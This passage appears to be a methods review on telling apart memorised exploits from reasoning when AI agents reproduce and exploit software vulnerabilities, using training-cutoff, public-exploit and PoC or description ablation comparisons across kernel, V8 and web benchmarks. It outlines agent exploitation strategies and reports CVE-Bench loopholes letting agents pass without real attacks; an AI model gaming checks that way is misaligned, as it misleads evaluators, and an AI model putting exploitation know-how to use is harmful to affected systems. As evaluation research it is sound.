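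Sources disagree even more about Claude Sonnet 4.6. Jang and colleagues used May 2025 as its cutoff. Anthropic's overview gives August 2025 for reliable knowledge and January 2026 for training data. Its support page, *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, says the training data ends in August 2025. A bug disclosed in October 2025 could therefore be in the training data according to the overview, but not according to the support page.

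Testers can estimate a cutoff themselves when the developer's dates are missing or inconsistent. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models about dated events in *LLMLagBench* to find where their knowledge ends, including models whose developers declare no cutoff. The same method could be used to estimate a cutoff date for Kimi K2.5, which Jang and colleagues had to leave out of their count.

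Testers also need to know exactly which model they are using. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) warns that a company hosting a model can update it or point the same name at a different one. A comparison that takes weeks could then mix results from models with different cutoffs. Dated version names reduce this risk, and CyberGym lists one for each OpenAI and Anthropic model it tested.

### When newer bugs are easier or harder

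Dating errors usually make a real gap look smaller. Differences in the mix of easy and hard bugs on each side of the cutoff can bias the result in either direction.

In *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers*, two models did better on issues fixed after the models' release than on older ones, possibly because few of the newer issues were of medium or high difficulty. When the newer issues are easier, that can offset a real advantage from memory on the older ones.

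The opposite can happen when a model knows the older code better. *CVE-Factory* (2026), which turns CVEs into code security tasks, found that models succeeded less often on CVEs published after their release. The agent using Qwen3-Coder needed 10.3 steps to reach its first successful edit on the newer CVEs, compared with 6.4 on the older ones. *CVE-Factory* attributes the gap mainly to familiarity with the older codebases, which helps a model find the faulty code faster even if it remembers nothing about the fix. In an exploit test, this familiarity would look like exploit recall.

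How researchers select bugs also affects these comparisons. Pu and colleagues kept 100 of 116 kernelCTF bugs, dropping those with no fix in the main Linux code and those whose kernels would not start in their setup. Their agent reproduced 56% of these, but 67% of the SyzDirect bugs, which an automated fuzzer had already triggered. If newer bugs enter a benchmark only if someone has quickly produced a working PoC, they will probably be easier to reproduce than the older ones, which would hide recall.

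CyberGym's older and newer bugs also entered the benchmark in different ways. For every model in the comparison, almost all of the "after" group comes from the 139 bugs that Wang and colleagues added themselves. They checked that the reference PoCs had similar lengths before and after the cutoff. This check is useful because agents do much worse when the PoC is long, but length is only one aspect of difficulty.

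Pu and colleagues checked whether two types of kernel bug were equally common before and after the cutoff. The share of bugs with a race condition differed by only 0.3 percentage points. The stronger model reproduced 29% of these bugs and 65% of the others, so race conditions would have to be about 28 points rarer among the newer bugs to hide a 10-point benefit from memorisation. Out-of-bounds bugs, in which the kernel reads or writes past the end of a piece of memory, made up 15.5% of the older bugs and 17.5% of the newer ones. The model reproduced these more often, so their small increase could have hidden some benefit, but less than one point.

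So these two properties do not explain the small gap, but others might. Success also depended on how much the developer's message about the patch revealed, which the balance checks did not cover.

### Adjusting for the mix of bugs

When the groups are not balanced, researchers can compare them within subsets of similar bugs and then combine the results. Pu and colleagues did this to compare types of bug, but not to compare bugs from before and after the cutoff. They asked whether use-after-free and double-free bugs, in which the kernel uses or frees memory it has already released, are harder than out-of-bounds bugs. The stronger model reproduced 42 of the 82 use-after-free and double-free bugs and 14 of the 16 out-of-bounds bugs. But 22 of the 82 were race conditions, compared with one of the 16, so the comparison was partly between races and non-races.

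They therefore split the bugs by whether they involved a race.

| | Out-of-bounds: reproduced / failed | Use-after-free or double-free: reproduced / failed |
|---|---|---|
| Race condition | 1 / 0 | 6 / 16 |
| No race condition | 13 / 2 | 36 / 24 |

The Mantel–Haenszel estimator combines the two rows into one odds ratio, where odds are successes divided by failures. For each row, it multiplies the use-after-free successes by the out-of-bounds failures and divides by the row's total. The results sum to 0/23 + 72/75 = 0.96. The same calculation with the use-after-free failures and the out-of-bounds successes gives 16/23 + 312/75 = 4.86. The odds ratio is 0.96/4.86 = 0.20, so the odds of reproducing a use-after-free or double-free bug were about a fifth of those for an out-of-bounds bug. Without the split, the ratio would have been 0.15, which slightly exaggerates the difference.

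If bug type made no difference, a combined ratio at least this far from 1 would arise by chance only about 2.3% of the time (Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, p = 0.023), so bug type seems to matter even after allowing for race conditions.

A cutoff comparison would replace the two bug types with "before" and "after", and its rows could separate bugs by type, subsystem or PoC length. But each extra property divides the bugs into smaller groups, and the race-condition row above already contains just one out-of-bounds bug. The method also can't correct for a property that nobody recorded.

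### Leaving out the months around the cutoff

A simple way to guard against a wrong cutoff date is to leave out bugs disclosed shortly before or after it. *Sifting the Noise* (2026), which tested whether agents can weed out false alarms from code scanners, used recent bugs whose faulty code and fix both came 10 to 12 months after the models' known cutoff. The agent still did well on them. However, the study's main test cases were in Java and the recent ones were in C and C++, so the results before and after the cutoff can't be cleanly compared.

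Leaving out the months in which a model's knowledge faded would shrink the sample. For a model like Haiku 5.5, it would remove about two dozen kernelCTF bugs at the rate Pu and colleagues found them. The remaining groups would also be further apart in time, so the software and the types of bug would have more time to change.

### Using a second model as a control

Comparing models with different cutoffs can help show whether a model does worse on later questions because it knows less or because the questions are harder. Li and colleagues asked models to answer questions about company earnings from memory. Haiku 5.5's success rate fell from 40% on results announced before its knowledge faded to 30% on those announced afterwards. The older Qwen2.5-72B, which should know little about either period, declined by almost as much on the same questions. Subtracting Qwen's decline left Haiku with a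 drop of only 0.7 points, so nearly all of its apparent loss of knowledge came from harder questions. For GPT-5.6-Sol, which fell from 87% to 31%, the same correction removed only 9 of the 56 points.

The useful vulnerabilities are those disclosed between two models' training cutoffs, because only the newer model's training data could include them. A tester would measure the newer model's lead on these bugs and subtract its lead on bugs disclosed after both cutoffs. If it leads by 25 points on the first group and 15 on the second, the extra 10 points may come from exposure to the first group in training. They may also come from the newer model's greater skill, if that skill helps more with the first group.

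CyberGym already contains some suitable bugs. Of the 142 from after GPT-4.1's cutoff, 88 are also from after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, which leaves 54 between the two cutoffs. But at success rates of around 10%, each model would solve only five or six of those 54. The older model also has to succeed often enough for harder bugs to lower its score, and the score of a model that solves 2% of tasks, as o4-mini did, could hardly fall.

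## Do agents do better when an exploit is public?

Hardly any studies report separate results for vulnerabilities with and without a public exploit, so there is little direct evidence on whether agents do better when one exists. Agents do much better when researchers give them a working PoC. This suggests that, for the bugs they solve only with this help, they did not remember an exploit well enough to use it.

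Comparing bugs with and without a public exploit separates them by whether the model could have read the exploit. This is closer to what we want to know than a training-cutoff comparison, which separates bugs by whether the model could have read about them at all. Testers can also use old bugs, so they don't have to wait for new ones.

### How the comparison works

The tester starts with vulnerabilities disclosed before the model's training cutoff and searches for an exploit for each one. Sources include Exploit-DB (a public archive of exploit code), Metasploit (a hacking toolkit with ready-made attack modules), GitHub and researchers' blogs. If any of them had a working exploit before the cutoff, the vulnerability goes in the "public exploit" group. The same agent then attempts every vulnerability. If it relies on remembered exploits, it should do better on that group than on the rest.

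An agent might do better on bugs with public exploits even without recalling the exploits, because people tend to write exploits for bugs that are easier to exploit or worth more. Lee and Brumley note that Google offers a $10,000 bounty on each V8 bug in their benchmark for the first working exploit against the deployed version, even though the bug is already known. Bugs that people tried and failed to exploit stay in the "no public exploit" group, along with bugs that are impossible to exploit.

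Suppose an agent remembers no exploits and can exploit 60% of easy bugs and 20% of hard ones. If 70% of the bugs with a public exploit are easy, but only 30% of the others are, the agent will succeed on 48% of the first group and 32% of the second, a 16-point gap caused entirely by the difference in difficulty.

The V8 bugs in *ExploitGym* come partly from human reports and partly from ClusterFuzz, Google's automated bug-finding system, and agents exploited the human-reported bugs more often. Wang and colleagues attribute this to severity, since people tend to report bugs with a clear security impact, while many of the crashes a fuzzer finds are shallow. People probably also write more about human-reported bugs, so a tester who looked only at the success rates could wrongly attribute the difference to recall.

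The bias can also go the other way. A large bounty draws experts to well-defended targets, so the bugs with public exploits may be in the software that is hardest to attack.

### What counts as a public exploit?

Some bugs have only a public proof of concept, as CVE-2024-2887 did until Paul's write-up, while others have a complete public exploit. Testers should record these as separate categories, because a yes-or-no label would not distinguish five lines of JavaScript that cause a crash from a complete exploit.

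Even a bug labelled "no PoC" may have a public one, because developers often add a test to the patch that triggers the bug. Wang and colleagues took the PoCs for their ClusterFuzz bugs from such tests because the fuzzer's own test cases are private. A search of exploit databases would miss these PoCs. If a model was trained on exploits that the tester missed, some of its successes from recall will be counted in the "no public exploit" group, and the gap between the groups will look smaller than it is.

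CVE-2024-0519, a memory flaw in V8, shows that a bug can be hard to label. In a post for Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, Brumley cites Mythos Preview's exploit for this bug as proof that the model does more than memorise, because there is no public exploit. A post on the model's case studies, quoted in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-41417* (2026), adds that the bug had no public report or working PoC, and that researchers had failed to reproduce it after a year of trying. Intruder, a security company, quotes someone else's remark that even after a year "we basically know nothing" about the bug.

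Other databases do report exploits. Strobes' *CVE-2024-0519* says that they are available, and EIP's *CVE-2024-0519* lists two. EIP's AI-written summary calls one of them a functional exploit, but it describes code that reproduces the bug and an analysis of the cause, which sounds more like a PoC than a full exploit. EIP also doesn't say when the code was published, so it may have come out after Mythos Preview's training data ended.

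In January 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the bug to its list of vulnerabilities used in real attacks, so attackers had an exploit even if none was public. The case is still good evidence that Mythos Preview did not copy a complete exploit, but weaker evidence that it worked out the trigger unaided.

Two more of Brumley's examples would be hard to label. For CVE-2024-7965, Mythos Preview wrote the first exploit for x86-64 processors, the kind in most desktop computers. An exploit for a different processor might have given the model part of the method. For CVE-2023-6702, the model used an approach that human experts had dismissed as too complicated. In what appears to be the same case in Lee and Brumley's paper, Lee and the original exploit's author had discussed the approach privately and rejected it. A bug like this belongs in the "public exploit" group, even though the model's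 solution was apparently not the published one.

### What existing studies show

Lee and Brumley, Jang and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all test agents on sets of bugs, some of which have public exploits, but none reports separate success rates for bugs with and without one. Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) come closest to doing so in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*. Their system of cooperating agents, which runs on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, sets up the vulnerable software, produces an exploit and writes a check that the exploit works. It reproduced 428 of 841 CVEs published between June 2024 and May 2025.

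Across the 25 most common types of flaw, agents succeeded on 178 of 319 CVEs (56%) with a PoC in the security advisory and 117 of 271 (43%) without one. These totals are sums of the results the researchers report for each type.

Recall should not explain this 13-point gap, because according to Ullah and colleagues all the CVEs came out after the models' training cutoffs. The agents could read the PoC in the advisory, so the gap must come from the help it gave them and from other differences between the two groups of bugs. If the CVEs had been older, we could easily have mistaken some of this gap for recall.

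The paper's overall totals also show the opposite pattern. The system reproduced 428 of the 841 CVEs, and 231 of those 428 had no PoC. About 49% of all 841 lacked one, so the success rate was roughly 56% without a PoC and 46% with one. If each CVE counts only once in the 25 types, both sets of figures can be right only if the system reproduced about 81% of the remaining CVEs without a PoC and 17% of those with one. That is hard to believe, and the two sets may define "PoC available" differently.

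The mix of software also affects the comparison. The most common type of flaw is cross-site scripting, where an attacker gets a website to run a script in another user's browser. The system reproduced 46% of these CVEs whether or not there was a PoC. But in web applications it reproduced 34 of 71 (48%) with a PoC and 10 of 28 (36%) without one. In software libraries it reproduced 9 of 15 (60%) with a PoC and 12 of 18 (67%) without one. Libraries were easier overall and made up a larger share of the CVEs without a PoC, which hid the difference in web applications.

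*ExploitGym* could provide a better test because its 193 Linux kernel tasks come from two sources, kernelCTF and syzbot. Wang and colleagues cut kernelCTF's published exploits down to minimal PoCs for their agents. Reports from syzbot, Google's automated testing service for the kernel, include a short program that triggers the bug but generally no exploit. The agent gets a PoC in both cases, but only the kernelCTF bugs have a complete solution that the model might remember.

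The paper gives only combined kernel results, with 22 successes for GPT-5.5 and 12 for Mythos Preview. Splitting them by source (kernelCTF or syzbot) would help but not settle the question, because someone has already exploited every kernelCTF bug, whereas some syzbot bugs may be impossible to exploit.

Wang and colleagues also argue that memorisation is less of a concern for *ExploitGym* as a whole, because complete solutions are not widely available for most of its 898 tasks. The results by type of software are consistent with this. With the usual defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited 107 of the 520 bugs in ordinary programs (21%), 38 of the 185 V8 bugs (21%) and 12 of the 193 kernel bugs (6%). Most of the bugs in ordinary programs came from automated testing, and few are likely to have a published exploit. Even if the model had remembered an exploit for every kernel bug it solved,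 recall would explain only 12 of its 157 successes. Some of the V8 bugs may also have public exploits, but the paper doesn't say how many.

These figures also show why a tester should not pool different kinds of software. The kernel tasks include the largest known set of published exploits in the benchmark, but Mythos Preview did worst on them because the kernel is harder to attack.

*A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that older models recalled few exploits. It tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on 100 web vulnerabilities with known working PoCs. Given only the description, the models produced valid PoCs for 8% of the vulnerabilities. If the known PoCs were public before training, the models cannot often have recalled them well enough to use them. Adding the relevant functions from the source code raised success to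 54% for DeepSeek-R1 and 38% for GPT-4o, so the models did far better with code to analyse than from memory.

### Giving the agent a PoC

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by running the same task twice, once with a reference PoC and once without. Jang and colleagues did this for all 45 of their kernel tasks. In both conditions, the agent had the description and the patch but could not search the web.

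The study covered 11 configurations, each pairing an agent program with a model. The table shows the number of tasks solved in one attempt.

| Configuration | Linux, without PoC | Linux, with PoC | Windows, without PoC | Windows, with PoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 14/25 | 23/25 | 1/20 | 8/20 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 7/25 | 19/25 | 0/20 | 5/20 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 5/25 | 12/25 | 1/20 | 7/20 |
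| OpenCode, Sonnet 4.6 | 4/25 | 10/25 | 0/20 | 6/20 |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 3/25 | 6/25 | 1/20 | 5/20 |
| Six weaker configurations combined | 1/150 | 10/150 | 0/120 | 2/120 |
| All | 34/275 | 80/275 | 3/220 | 33/220 |

Across both systems, successes rose from 37 to 113 out of 495. A PoC shows the agent how to reach the bug, and often which objects to allocate and in what order. The agent still has to turn that into the primitive the task requires, and most attempts failed even with a PoC.

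If a model could recall a full exploit for a bug, the PoC should add little, because the exploit already includes a way to trigger the bug. If an agent solves a task only with the PoC, that is a sign that the model had not recalled anything useful.

Google's public repository has full exploits for 16 of the benchmark's 20 Linux CVEs, including CVE-2023-6931, CVE-2024-26581 and CVE-2024-26809, which together account for five tasks. No configuration solved any of the five without a PoC, but Opus 4.6 solved all five when given one. Jang and colleagues do not say when each exploit appeared, but the CVE numbers date from 2023 and 2024, and Opus 4.6 has a stated cutoff of May 2025. The exploits were therefore probably available when the model was trained, but it apparently could not make use of them.

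### How far the inference goes

The result for any one task could be luck. Jang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on the 25 Linux tasks five times with a PoC, and it solved between 8 and 13 of them per run. If an agent has a 40% chance of solving a task whether or not it has the PoC, it will fail without the PoC and succeed with it in 24% of paired runs (0.6 × 0.4). A tester therefore needs several runs in each condition to draw conclusions about a particular bug.

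However, luck is a poor explanation for the overall result. With the PoC, Opus 4.6 failed on only two Linux tasks, one of which no configuration solved in either condition. So at most one task can have gone from success without the PoC to failure with it, while nine or ten went from failure to success. If the PoC made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur about 1% of the time or less.

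Failure without a PoC does not completely rule out recall, because an agent can have a full exploit and still fail. In a separate experiment, Jang and colleagues gave Claude Code with Opus 4.6 the complete exploits for those 16 CVEs and asked it to build tasks from them, each with a working primitive. It produced only 9 of the 20 primitives that human researchers had chosen, plus seven others. For CVE-2024-26581, it pursued the wrong kind of primitive and passed no checks. The agent had to choose which primitive to build, which the benchmark specifies, so this experiment was harder in that respect, but perfect recall of an exploit still would not guarantee a perfect score on the benchmark.

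A PoC might also help a model recall a published exploit. Language models can sometimes continue a memorised text once they see the beginning, and the code that triggers a bug could serve as that beginning. If a model succeeds only when given the PoC, we can infer that it otherwise lacked something it needed, but not whether it completed the attack by recall or by reasoning.

*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) gives a simpler example of unreliable knowledge. It tested automated hacking systems on CVE-2021-42013, a flaw in the Apache web server. Some systems running DeepSeek-V3.2 exploited the flaw, but not consistently, and the study attributes six of the successes to the model happening to construct the right payload. The study also found that one system's collection of proof-of-concept exploits gave agents crucial guidance. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more consistent than DeepSeek,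 perhaps because they remembered the attack better or were better at working it out.

Removing a PoC can also remove other useful information. Ullah and colleagues withheld the security advisories, including the PoCs, for 15 CVEs that their system had reproduced consistently. The system still reproduced 11. Most of the failures came from setting up the software and checking the result, because the advisories had also explained which versions and settings to use. For CVE-2024-4340, a flaw in a Python library, the agents found a test in the patch that closely resembled the missing PoC and built their exploit from it. To measure the value of the PoC alone, a tester would need to leave the rest of the advisory in place and remove any such test from the patch.

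### Tasks solved without a PoC

When an agent succeeds without a PoC, it may have remembered the exploit or worked it out from the patch. Jang and colleagues set new target values on every run, but they say neither of their conditions is free of contamination, because the models may have seen public write-ups and exploits in training.

Sonnet 4.6's attack on CVE-2022-0185, a Linux bug from 2022, shows how hard it can be to tell recall from reasoning. Without a PoC, the agent planned to place a faulty buffer next to another object in memory and corrupt that object's recorded length, so that the kernel would leak data. It calculated that filling the buffer would take 819 calls. It also wrote a debugger script to find the address of a symbol that the kernel does not normally expose. The agent clearly worked out some of the details for this target, but the overall plan could have come from something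 the model had read.

The same ambiguity applies to Mythos Preview's 18 V8 exploits in Lee and Brumley's benchmark. Knowing which of those bugs had a public exploit before the model's cutoff would reduce that ambiguity.

This ambiguity will grow as models improve. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 25 Linux tasks without a PoC, so a PoC could make a difference on only the other 11. A model that solved all 25 unaided would show no gap, whether or not it had memorised the exploits.

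## What does removing or shortening the vulnerability description show?

Removing the description mainly shows how much help an agent needs to find a bug. Older agents needed a lot, while the newest can often do without a description if they have the patched program. The test shows less about recall, because a description gives the agent facts but may also remind the model of an exploit it saw in training, and removing the text takes away both.

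### The 2024 result

In 2024, Fang and colleagues ran their GPT-4 agent on the same 15 vulnerabilities with and without the CVE description. At pass@5, it exploited 13 of them (87%) with the description and one (7%) without it. The researchers concluded that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it.

Without the description, the agent identified the right vulnerability in five of the 15 cases (33.3%) but exploited only one of those five. It also took fewer actions per run, averaging 21.3 compared with 24.3 with the description. On the web flaw CVE-2024-24524, it first listed several kinds of attack that might work, then typically chose one, such as SQL injection (entering database commands into a web form), and tried variations of it instead of switching to another.

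Fang and colleagues report that the agent identified 55.6% of the vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's training cutoff. There were 11 of those, and no whole number out of 11 gives 55.6%, but five out of nine does. Perhaps they left out the two post-cutoff vulnerabilities that the agent couldn't exploit even with a description. In that case, all five vulnerabilities it identified were disclosed after the cutoff and it identified none of the four older ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect from recall. But this is a guess about the calculation, and four cases are very few.

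### Facts and reminders

An agent can use the facts in a description without remembering anything about the bug. One CyberGym description names a function, ReadMNGImage, and states that the bug occurs when a certain part of an image file is shorter than five bytes. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an agent using GPT-4.1 searched the source code for the names in the description, read the function and found a sample image in the right format. Its first malformed image had no effect, but adding one more byte crashed the program.

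The vulnerability description can also remind the model of an exploit, just as a PoC might, because a phrase that often appeared next to an exploit in the training data may lead the model to reproduce that exploit. Prompted recall is recall that happens only because something in the task reminded the model of the exploit. The CVE number is the clearest example of such a reminder, because it contains almost no information about the bug but usually appears in write-ups and exploit code.

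Either role can explain the fall from 87% to 7%. An agent that reasons does worse without a description because it doesn't know where to look. An agent that has memorised all 15 exploits may also do worse, because it doesn't know which one to use. The agent in this study could also search the web, and a description gave it something to search for.

The difficulty of finding the bug is enough to explain the result, even if the description didn't prompt any recall. The agent may have identified each of the five vulnerabilities in only one of its five runs, leaving it one real attempt at exploiting each. With the description, 40% of individual runs succeeded. At that rate we would expect two successes in five attempts, and one or none about a third of the time, so the single success without the description is unsurprising. This explanation doesn't rule out prompted recall in the runs with a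 description, although only four of those successes were on vulnerabilities from before the cutoff.

### When the agent attacks a different bug

Removing the description can also change which bug the agent attacks. In *CVE-Bench*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) tested three agents running GPT-4o on 40 critical web application vulnerabilities published in May and June 2024. They ran the agents with the public CVE description (the one-day setting) and without it (zero-day), allowing five attempts per task. The best success rates were 25% with the description and 13% without it, although the paper's introduction gives 13% as the best one-day result.

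One of the three, a general-purpose agent called AutoGPT, did better without the description. Zhu and colleagues found from its logs that it had sometimes exploited an easier vulnerability than the one described. The benchmark allows this because it accepts any of eight outcomes, such as logging in as the administrator, whatever flaw the agent uses. In a one-day run from the paper's case study, for instance, AutoGPT had the description of CVE-2024-37831, which concerns one page of a payroll system, but got in through a flaw in the login form. A description can therefore hurt an agent by steering it towards a harder target. Because the benchmark accepts any flaw, a success also doesn't show that the agent exploited the listed CVE, let alone that it remembered how.

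The original scores are also unreliable. *CVE-Bench v2.0* (Zhu, Kellermann and Kang) describes two ways agents could pass without a real attack. On three tasks, the agent was supposed to make the web application contact a forbidden server, but it could pass by contacting the server itself. On nine others, it could pass by getting a delay command into the database's log, even if the command never ran. Fixing these problems lowered success rates by up to 10% and 32.5% respectively. These are presumably relative decreases, since nine tasks make up only 22.5% of the benchmark. The new version also fixes the payroll task, where an attacker could open the administrator's page without logging in. The 25% and 13% predate these corrections, so both are probably too high, and the gap between them could be too large or too small.

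Newer models score far higher. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists GPT-5.3-Codex at 90% in the zero-day setting, without source code, on 34 of the 40 tasks. That result comes from version 1.0 of the benchmark, so it may include some of the false successes. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) gives 93% for GPT-5.6 Sol but doesn't name the setting. When scores are this high, a description can add little, so we can no longer learn much from comparing runs with and without one on this benchmark.

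A high score without a description doesn't rule out recall either. All 40 vulnerabilities had long been public when these models came out, and a web application often displays its own name, which may be enough to prompt recall of a known exploit.

### Adding information in steps

Some researchers give a model very little information at first and then add more, which shows what kind of help matters. *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models* did this for 100 web vulnerabilities. It counted a model as successful only if all three attempts produced a working PoC.

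| What the model received | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 8% | 8% |
| Description and patch | 13% | 20% |
| Description, patch and full text of the patched files | 21% | 34% |
| Description, patch and the relevant functions | 38% | 54% |

The eight vulnerabilities that the models could handle from the description alone had unusually helpful descriptions. Three explained how to exploit the flaw, and five clearly identified its cause, such as the vulnerable component and parameter. This is consistent with the models reasoning from the facts in the descriptions. If the descriptions had mainly reminded the models of exploits they already knew, vaguer descriptions that named the product and the type of flaw should sometimes have been enough.

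The researchers also tried the reverse, giving a model only the CVE number. The resulting PoCs had the wrong software, flaw type and attack method. This directly tests prompted recall, because the number identifies the vulnerability but contains almost no information about it. Their conclusion that memory had a negligible influence goes a little too far. They don't say how many numbers they tried, and a model that can't connect an arbitrary number to an exploit might still recognise the product and the faulty page.

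CyberGym tests agents at four levels of information. At level 0 the agent gets only the source code, and level 1 adds the description. Level 2 adds a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running when the program crashed, and level 3 adds the patch and the corrected code. GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the vulnerabilities at level 0 and 9.4% at level 1, and it did even better with the stack trace and the patch.

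Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rephrase the message the developer attached to the fix, instead of using published CVE descriptions. The typical result is only 24 words long. Rephrasing keeps the facts but changes the wording, so these descriptions should be less likely to trigger recall than the original text. The jump from level 0 to level 1 is therefore more likely to come from the facts, though a function name could still trigger recall.

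### Crossing the description with the date

The model should have no memory of a vulnerability disclosed after its training cutoff for a description to trigger. If descriptions help more on older vulnerabilities than on newer ones, prompted recall is a possible reason. Wang and colleagues report enough about GPT-4.1 to make this comparison. The count for older vulnerabilities without a description can be calculated from the overall rate of 3.5%.

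| GPT-4.1 on CyberGym | Disclosed before cutoff | Disclosed after cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Without description | about 48/1,365 (3.5%) | 5/142 (3.5%) |
| With description | 133/1,365 (9.7%) | 8/142 (5.6%) |

Without a description, the agent did equally well on older and newer vulnerabilities. It succeeded on 3.5% of the older ones, so even if all of those successes came from memory, the model would have recalled a usable PoC unprompted for only one in 28.

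But equal rates this low don't rule out a role for memory. With five successes in 142 attempts, the true rate on newer vulnerabilities could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 8%. If it were 1.5%, memory could account for more than half of the agent's successes on the older ones. An agent would also usually get no credit for finding or remembering a flaw other than the one the benchmark tested for.

The description raised the success rate by 6.2 percentage points on older vulnerabilities and 2.1 points on newer ones. Prompted recall would produce this pattern, but chance could also explain it. The 2.1-point gain comes from a difference of three successes, and the 95% interval for the 4.1-point difference between the two gains runs from about −1 to +9 points if the four success rates are treated as independent. A newer model that succeeds on half the tasks would give a more informative answer,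 provided that enough vulnerabilities postdate its cutoff.

### Removing the message but keeping the patch

Pu and colleagues separated the explanation of a bug from its location by removing the developer's message from each kernel patch. They told the agent not to look up the message in the code's history, then checked the logs and found that it obeyed. The agent could still see which lines the patch changed, so it had much less to search than an agent given no information.

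They also sorted the messages into three grades by how much each reveals. The table shows how many bugs each model reproduced with and without the message.

| What the message reveals | Bugs | GPT-5.1 Codex Max, with | Without | GPT-5.1 Codex, with | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sign that there is a bug to trigger | 13 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| That a bug exists, but not how to trigger it | 79 | 44 | 29 | 38 | 28 |
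| How to trigger the bug | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| All | 100 | 56 | 39 | 47 | 36 |

Without the messages, the stronger model failed on 23 bugs that it had reproduced before and succeeded on 6 that it hadn't. The weaker model failed on 18 that it had reproduced before and succeeded on 7 that it hadn't. McNemar's test uses only the results that changed and calculates how likely chance alone would be to produce a split at least this uneven. It gives p = 0.002 for the stronger model and p = 0.04 for the weaker one.

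The 13 uninformative messages help show whether messages aid agents by supplying facts about the bug or by reminding them of a write-up. These messages contain almost no information about the bug, but their wording could still remind a model of a write-up that quotes them. Removing them did not lower the agents' performance overall, while removing the informative messages lowered it considerably. This suggests that messages help by supplying facts, though 13 bugs are too few to be sure, and the patch could have reminded the models just as well as the message.

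Pu and colleagues broke down their results by grade, but not by date, when they measured the effect of removing the messages. Their data would allow the same kind of comparison as the CyberGym figures, with much higher success rates and 42 bugs from after the cutoff.

They also describe a bug where the message and the patch misled the agents. Both pointed to one kind of kernel object, which holds data for firewall rules, and the agents tried to corrupt it. The published exploit corrupts a different but related kind of object that neither the message nor the patch mentions. No version of the agent triggered the bug. A model that remembered the exploit would have known which object to attack, so these models had either never seen the exploit or couldn't recall it.

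### Newer agents with wrong or missing descriptions

*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) incidentally tests what happens when the description is wrong. Ding and Wu compared each task's description and patch with the crash report for the bug the agent is supposed to reproduce. In 110 of the 1,507 tasks, both the description and the patch concern a different bug. They then ran a GLM-5.3 agent on the whole benchmark, giving it each task's description and source code, and assessed which bug each successful PoC triggered.

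The agent passed 85.3% of all tasks under the usual rule, and 78.8% when it also had to trigger the intended bug. Under the stricter rule, it passed 86.3% of the tasks in which the audit found no problem and 34.5% of the 110 tasks with the wrong description. In those 110 tasks, 40% of the PoCs that passed under the usual rule triggered a different bug.

This drop could reflect either role of the description, since a description of the wrong bug supplies the wrong facts and would also remind a model of the wrong exploit. The agent still succeeded on 38 of the 110 intended bugs (35%), while GPT-4.1 managed only 3.5% with no description at all, so newer agents seem to depend much less on a correct one. The comparison is rough because some of the wrong descriptions may still have led the agent to the right part of the program. Ding and Wu also relied on a language model for many of their judgements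 about which bug a PoC triggered, and nobody has independently checked those judgements.

*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) removed the description. Its 100 tasks use bugs from CyberGym, but instead of source code the agent gets the compiled program from before and after the fix, stripped of function and variable names. Even without a description, agents running GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 produced a valid PoC for 88%, 85% and 64% of the tasks, respectively.

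Wijayadi and colleagues compared results with and without the vulnerability description on 50 of the tasks. GPT-5.6 succeeded on 90% without it and 86% with it, while Kimi K3 succeeded on 64% without it and 70% with it. These differences amount to two or three tasks and go in opposite directions. For agents that can compare the program before and after the fix, the description apparently adds little, whether as a source of facts or as a reminder.

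That makes prompted recall from the description an unlikely explanation for most of these PoCs. The model could still recall the bug from the program itself, since compiled programs usually contain error messages and other recognisable text. The result also concerns only crashes. The same three agents turned only 20%, 6% and none of the 100 bugs into working exploits, and a description might matter more for that step. The patched program did seem to help with exploitation. On a set of 20 tasks, GPT-5.6 exploited five with the patched program and two without it.

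### Removing one detail at a time

Removing the description in stages would separate its two roles better than removing it all at once. The tester would first remove details that can only serve as reminders, then also remove those an agent needs for reasoning.

| Detail removed | What a reasoning agent loses | What a drop in success would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| CVE number | Almost nothing | Prompted recall, or an online lookup if the test allows one |
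| Product name | Little, if it has the source code | Recall of the exploit, or general knowledge of the product |
| Location of the flaw | A place to start | Mainly that the bug is hard to find |
| Type of bug | An idea of what to look for and which techniques to use | That the agent needed this fact, or a reminder of general techniques |
| All remaining text | How to trigger the bug and what it allows | That the bug is hard to find or understand |

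Removing the CVE number gives the clearest test because a drop in success has few explanations other than recall. If success doesn't drop, that is weaker evidence against recall, since the product name and bug type may be enough to trigger it.

The product name is harder to remove because it usually appears throughout the source code, in file names, comments and copyright notices. Deleting it only from the description changes little. The tester would also have to change names in the code, as *CheckerBench* did with the identifiers in its tasks. Even then, a drop in the score could mean that the model had relied on familiarity with the software rather than memory of an exploit.

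Removing the bug type from the description could also take away a legitimate reminder, since an agent that reads "use-after-free" may think of the standard ways to exploit such bugs. A drop in performance at this step is therefore weak evidence of whether the model remembered an exploit for the particular bug.

These details rarely come in separate sentences. *BountyBench* (2025) builds its tasks from reports that researchers submit to companies for a reward. Each report has a title, details of the vulnerability and steps to reproduce it. One title, "idor bug to delete any org project in lunary-ai/lunary", gives the type of bug (a missing check on who may access what), its effect and the product. Cutting a report section by section would remove facts and reminders together, so the tester has to rewrite the text at each stage. The tester also has to check the other materials, such as tests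 in the patch that trigger the bug. Lee and Brumley considered removing such tests from the V8 patches but left the patches complete.

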